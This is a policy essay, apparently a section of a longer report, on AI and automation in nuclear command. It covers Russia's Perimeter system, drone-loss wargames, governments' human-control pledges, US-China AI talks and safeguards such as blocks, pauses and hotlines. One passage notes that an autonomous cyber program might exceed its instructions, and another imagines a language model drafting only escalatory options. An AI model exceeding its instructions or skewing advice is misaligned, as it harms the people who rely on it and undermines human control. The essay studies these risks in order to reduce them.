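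*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a smaller role for the people in the bunker. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system. He wrote that the General Staff activated it by sending part of the launch codes to a radio station, where a small team only had to carry out certain mechanical procedures. The rest was automated. Rockets would then fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting orders that could launch the missiles without any action by their crews. The Soviets tested this on 13 November 1984, when one rocket relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan.

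The two accounts disagree on the most important point, whether an officer in the bunker could refuse, and the public record does not settle it. In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, Ryabikhin (2019) writes that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was still on duty. He adds that its capabilities remain officially unknown, and mentions unconfirmed information that it uses AI software.

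Perimeter may have made a Soviet first strike less likely. Two people who knew the system told Thompson that it was designed to restrain Soviet leaders from launching too early in a crisis, according to an extract in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. In the model, being sure of retaliating lowers *S*, the harm from a nuclear war that the opponent starts. With *D* = 50 and *F* = 60, reducing *S* from 100 to 75 raises the pre-emption threshold from 0.20 to 0.40.

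That benefit depends on accurate sensors, and RAND lists Perimeter (Dead Hand) falsely indicating an attack as one of three main ways an inadvertent nuclear war could begin. Perimeter is also not a precedent for the threat in the Estonia experiment. The Soviet Union built it to respond to a nuclear attack, and kept it secret for years, during which it could not frighten an enemy into backing down.

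The United States handled the same problem mainly by giving people authority. Blair writes that American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Versions of this arrangement existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but someone had to decide to use them, as The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains.

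Very few scholars favour automating nuclear use. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, however, have argued that the United States needs a dead hand of its own, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). Their reason is that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to respond that an attack on Washington might prevent any order to retaliate. This is a serious problem, but delegating authority to surviving commanders also addresses it, and keeps the decision with people who can doubt a sensor's warning.

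### When the loss is only a machine

The best evidence that machines can make escalation less likely comes from drone shootdowns. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested this difference in seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. None of the four teams that lost a Predator drone recommended a military strike, while all three teams that lost a plane with a crew of four did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, a split this clean would happen by chance about once in 35 times. In a separate survey,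 158 American officers favoured harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

The teams that lost a drone joked about it, and one agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks. One team planned to send fighter escorts with future drones, which would put pilots in danger.

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone worth about $130 million. Relations were already tense because President Trump had pulled out of the nuclear deal with Iran, as The World's *Ladder theory, part I* (2022) recounts. Trump said that he called off air strikes ten minutes before they were due, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. He said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". Trump could change his mind because there was time between the shootdown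 and the planned strikes, and a system set to retaliate for any lost aircraft would have removed that chance.

These drones had remote pilots, so the cases are evidence about removing the crew, not about delegating decisions to a machine. They are consistent with RAND's view that unmanned forces under human control are the least likely to escalate a conflict. Each case also involved the loss of a single aircraft in a crisis, not repeated losses in a war. Lin-Greenberg accepts that mounting losses could provoke a stronger response, and found in another wargame that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect little retaliation.

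Losing a drone is less likely to provoke a deadly response than losing a crewed aircraft, but an enemy may attack drones more often, which could cancel the benefit. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft has a 40 per cent chance of leading to a deadly response, and the loss of a drone only 5 per cent. If the enemy shoots down ten drones for every crewed aircraft it would have attacked, the chance of at least one deadly response is again about 40 per cent. In RAND's game, China attacked unmanned ships and aircraft until the United States and Japan sank a crewed submarine.

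A threat is also weaker when the state making it would lose little if its forces were destroyed. Players in RAND's game found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than unmanned ones, although allies may not see a switch to unmanned forces as a weaker commitment. But losing some unmanned machines, such as early-warning satellites, could alarm a government far more than losing a drone.

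## Rules, agreements and technical limits that could stop a climb

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Such a rule can stop a machine from starting a nuclear war, but a leader could still start one because of a false warning, a misread attack or bad advice. Technical limits, hotlines and changes to nuclear forces could make those mistakes rarer. Governments may refuse limits if they cannot check that the other side is following them.

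### What governments have promised

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only that decision and does not define "human control". The Arms Control Association quotes seven states' statements on the subject in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| State | Occasion | Promise |
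|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | To keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, August 2022 | To maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
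| Russia | Report to the 2026 NPT review | That "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the nuclear field (in translation) |
| China | White paper on arms control, November 2025 | That it is essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and keep relevant weapons systems under control |
| India | Speech to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | That "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
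| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations on military AI | That it "supports" meaningful human control over nuclear use and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

Israel and North Korea are the two missing states. A stricter count might also leave out Pakistan, which endorsed the principle without describing its own forces.

Governments have not agreed on what key terms mean. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about terms such as "human control" and "human in the loop". Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the United States and China to define the phrase together, so that they cannot use the same language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. Jiang made the proposal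 in September 2026 alongside Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, whose American and Chinese teams wrote separate glossaries of AI terms so that each could see what the other meant, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

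In December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that AI in nuclear command "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quotes the resolution in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and adds that the major nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on how to put the principle into practice. He also notes that an American draft of voluntary guidelines on military AI in 2023 included human control of nuclear decisions, but the published version does not.

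American law does not ban AI from nuclear command and control. In December 2024 Congress declared it national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (reprinted by CustomsMobile), but the clause forbids no particular system and sets no penalty. The safeguards include checks that an order is genuine and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

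Some members of Congress want to go further. A Senate bill would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to execute a nuclear launch, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. A broader draft from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) would classify nuclear command, intelligence support for lethal targeting, and decision support in time-sensitive operations as "high-consequence" uses of AI. The Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that a Senate panel had approved rules on both by July 2026. By mid-October, the annual defence bill had passed the House and a Senate committee but not the full Senate, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

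### The September dialogue and the Shenzhen understanding

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' texts, which are almost identical. The White House wrote of "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", and China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". Neither passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. The next round of talks was due in November.

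Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these steps as confidence-building measures, the voluntary arrangements that the United States and the Soviet Union used to make their behaviour clearer to each other. She argues that they are not arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI and include no enforcement or verification. As a confidence-building measure, the channel would succeed if it stopped one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

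The second step has a wider scope but no published text. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described what they had agreed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
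- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, and that neither side has explained how it will work.

The three versions would have very different effects in a war over Taiwan. The first would bar a destroyer's missile defences from firing without an operator's involvement, which neither navy is likely to accept. A president could satisfy the third by approving a campaign once, however many of the later strikes software chose by itself. The understanding could still matter because it is the first between the two leaders to cover conventional combat, where the pressure to automate is strongest, but nobody can say what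 would violate it.

### What a launch rule leaves out

A government that keeps its nuclear pledge cannot make the kind of automated threat that British members of parliament considered in the Estonia experiment, and its enemies have one less reason to fear a launch by mistake. Governments also give up little by making the pledge. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party leader, has the authority to order a nuclear launch, and AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than others to hand over such decisions.

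The leader in the simple model whose pre-emption threshold is 0.20 could order a first strike without breaking any promise in the table. Suppose conventional strikes have hit a headquarters that also served nuclear forces. A warning program misreads an exercise and raises the leader's estimate of *p* from 0.10 to 0.35. A language model drafts four responses, none of them a ceasefire. Officers pass on the warning and the list, and the leader personally orders the strike.

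The American, British and French promises also cover "informing" a decision, but they require human involvement and do not exclude AI. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help analyse large streams of data. Two months later the administration repeated its pledge to keep a human in the loop, which still allows AI to be used in this way.

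*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavskikh, 2025) recommends red lines on the type and extent of AI in nuclear and related systems, not only on who gives the final order. Diplomats have paid less attention to the nuclear risks from decision-support systems and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*.

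### Seven measures and how each could fail

The measures below act earlier than a launch rule. Some are formal proposals, while others apply the lessons of past accidents to AI.

| Measure | How it works | Route it closes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated block | Software holds any attack on a nuclear-related target until a senior person unlocks it | Attacks on nuclear forces that no leader chose | The database omits the target's nuclear role, or commanders switch the block off |
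| Protected-site list | Planners spare named sites, or two governments exchange lists of them | Attacks on shared headquarters, radars and transmitters | The list reveals secrets, and the enemy shelters conventional weapons at the sites |
| Forced pause | Automated attacks stop after a set number until a commander renews permission | Exchanges that outrun leaders | The enemy keeps attacking |
| Independent warning channel | Separate sensors, software and staff check each alarm | False evidence of attack | The two channels share a hidden fault |
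| Crisis testing | Testers add deadlines, jamming, false data and a losing war | Bad advice and misplaced trust | A real war differs from the tests, or a supplier replaces the model |
| Crisis hotline | One government tells the other that an act was an accident | Misread accidents and signals | Nobody answers, or the caller lies |
| Forces that can wait | Weapons survive an attack, so leaders need not launch on a warning | Striking first for fear of losing the forces | The enemy learns to find the weapons, or both sides rush to raise their alert levels |

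Kimball proposes building "firebreaks" into command software to block steps towards nuclear escalation unless a person approves them. He would also keep AI in early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. Jiang wants a red line against autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems. Sisson would let only people initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on these systems, since an autonomous program might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim could not easily tell that it had.

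A block can protect only the targets that its database identifies. In the earlier example of a bombing campaign, the chance of hitting at least one target with an unrecognised nuclear role was 29 per cent on the first day and 91 per cent within a week. If better intelligence let the software recognise four out of five such targets, and commanders spared them, the chances would fall to 7 and 38 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the risk would still be serious in a long war.

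Blocks also delay strikes. If a senior officer takes half an hour to unlock a strike on a DF-26 launcher, the truck carrying it, travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, could be 20 kilometres away. Commanders whose ships are under fire would press for an exemption for mobile launchers, which are among the weapons whose loss would most frighten Beijing.

**Protected-site lists.** A government can give its own forces a list of sites not to attack, or exchange such lists with an enemy. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. Their lists cover places such as reactors and fuel plants, which are easier to name than a secret command post. If China and the United States exchanged lists of command posts, China would have to reveal which of its headquarters serve nuclear forces, and the United States could use that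 information to attack them. A list of fixed sites would also not protect submarines or missiles on trucks.

**Forced pauses.** Stock exchanges can halt all traders at once, but no authority can do the same to two armies. A force can still limit itself, for example by letting its software answer only six attacks before a commander has to renew permission. If each round of the exchange is 5 per cent heavier than the last, the attacks are 34 per cent heavier when the commander reviews the situation. Without a pause, they would be 34 times as heavy after 72 rounds. This works only if the enemy's increases are replies to the force's own attacks. An enemy that is escalating on purpose may wait for the pause and then strike. Pausing attacks while keeping missile defences running would reduce this danger, though a ship can still run out of interceptors.

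**Independent warning channels.** A second detector helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 and two of the detectors from the earlier example both give an alarm, there is a 99 per cent chance that the attack is real, provided the detectors err independently. If one in ten of their false alarms has a common cause, such as the same AI program processing both feeds, the chance drops to about half. A government that adds AI to its warning system therefore needs to keep at least one channel free of that AI, even if that channel is less accurate.

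Tests of AI systems need to simulate crisis conditions, including deadlines like those in Payne's games, and testers have to repeat them whenever a supplier replaces the model. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls for military officials to report regularly on their nuclear uses of AI and submit to independent audits. Governments can also conduct *fail-safe reviews* of their own nuclear forces, looking for ways an accident, an intruder or a faulty system could cause a launch. The European Leadership Network's *From risk to reduction* presents a brief by Julia Berghofer on how France and Britain could carry out such reviews, alone or together.

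**Crisis hotlines.** Jiang proposes a dedicated military line for AI incidents, on which one government could tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Calls on such a line might go unanswered. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A hotline would be useless in an exchange that lasts an hour if a reply took that long.

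The leader receiving the call also has to believe it. Suppose a leader with a threshold of 0.20 puts *p* at 0.35, and the enemy calls to say that an attack was an accident. A government that had really suffered an accident would make the call 90 per cent of the time, and one preparing a nuclear strike would make it 60 per cent of the time as a trick. The call then lowers *p* to 0.26, and the leader still strikes first. If a government preparing a strike would make the call only 30 per cent of the time, *p* falls to 0.15 and the leader waits. A caller can make the message more convincing by also doing something an attacker would be reluctant to do, such as recalling its drones or shutting down the system that caused the accident.

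In the simple model, a secure second-strike capability lets a leader wait out most false alarms, even when facing a terrible defeat. Governments can also lower alert levels, store some warheads apart from their missiles, and give up plans to launch on warning. Kimball also proposes an agreement that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack.

Such forces can become vulnerable if AI makes submarines and mobile missiles easier to track. A state that has lowered its alert level may also raise it again in a crisis, and the enemy could think it is preparing to strike. American law is another obstacle. It requires the Air Force to deploy at least 400 intercontinental missiles, and Congress has now made that minimum permanent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. These missiles sit in fixed silos, so a president who waits after a warning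 of attack risks losing them.

### Can either side check?

Nuclear arms control relied on things that inspectors could count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from the outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do in a war. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks reach their outputs, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and see confidence-building measures as an alternative.

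An inspection could also reveal secrets, because to prove that a targeting system spares nuclear sites, its owner would have to show a rival which of the rival's sites it knows about. The US and Chinese governments both want the speed that a rule might take away. Lonergan quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. If only one side keeps to a slower pace, it may lose ships or the war.

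These objections are much stronger against some measures than others. A forced pause can put a state at a disadvantage if its enemy does not pause too, and exchanging lists requires both governments to take part. But a state that builds an independent warning channel, tests its software on scenarios in which it is losing a war, or makes its forces more survivable is less likely to start a nuclear war by mistake, whatever the enemy does. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) recommends self-imposed limits because agreements on AI are hard to verify. Physical measures are easier to check from a distance than software. Kimball argues that the five main nuclear powers could freeze their numbers of strategic launchers and verify the freeze largely with satellites and other remote means.

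Perry World House's paper of November 2026 answers the claim that AI moves too fast for diplomacy. It argues that the speed of AI research matters less than how fast armed forces can absorb the results, because a new capability has to become part of training, doctrine and routine. Agreements reached now would therefore govern capabilities that remain in flux "for years rather than months". The paper adds that much military AI comes from commercial firms, whose standards and testing practices are partly public. Negotiators could refer to those practices without exposing a secret programme.

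Maven's record supports only part of this argument. Its number of users doubled during 2026, but there was little public evidence that its command functions were spreading as fast. Armed forces seem to distribute software quickly but take longer to reorganise their decisions around it. An agreement is more likely to last if it restricts a function, such as sending AI warnings directly to a launch system, because the restriction still makes sense when a new model replaces the old one.

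### What China says it wants

Chinese officials have described the danger much as Western analysts have. In a 2021 position paper, quoted by Lonergan, China warned that military AI could lead to "the deepening of strategic miscalculation, undermining of strategic mutual trust, escalation of conflicts". Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a United Nations meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles, while the United States divides the subject among several agencies. A writer for China-US Focus warns that without crisis channels, a high-speed battlefield "could exceed the control of human commanders".

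China's leaders also want the military advantages. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote in September that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", and cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. Beijing also insists that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding on military decisions, but Chinese officials may find it hard to separate the two. Responding to earlier work by Sisson, Xiao (2025) agrees in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the two countries have a special responsibility to govern military AI, and sees "significant challenges that hinder genuine dialogue" in their rivalry.

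### The Rome declaration

Nobel laureates and other experts who met at the Vatican from 14 to 16 July 2026 asked governments for a treaty, as Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Their declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), became known as the Rome declaration. It calls for a ban on the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The declaration does not bind any government. It also does not define "reckless", so any nuclear-armed state could sign such a treaty and maintain that its own use of AI was careful.

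Elsewhere in the declaration, the participants asked nuclear-armed states to conduct fail-safe reviews, refrain from cyberattacks on nuclear command, strengthen crisis communications, extend decision time and move away from launch-on-warning. A government could act on these requests without settling what counts as reckless or agreeing with others on what AI is, and it could begin several of the steps alone. Most of them would help with a false alarm from any source, including a faulty chip like the one that alarmed American bomber crews in 1980.
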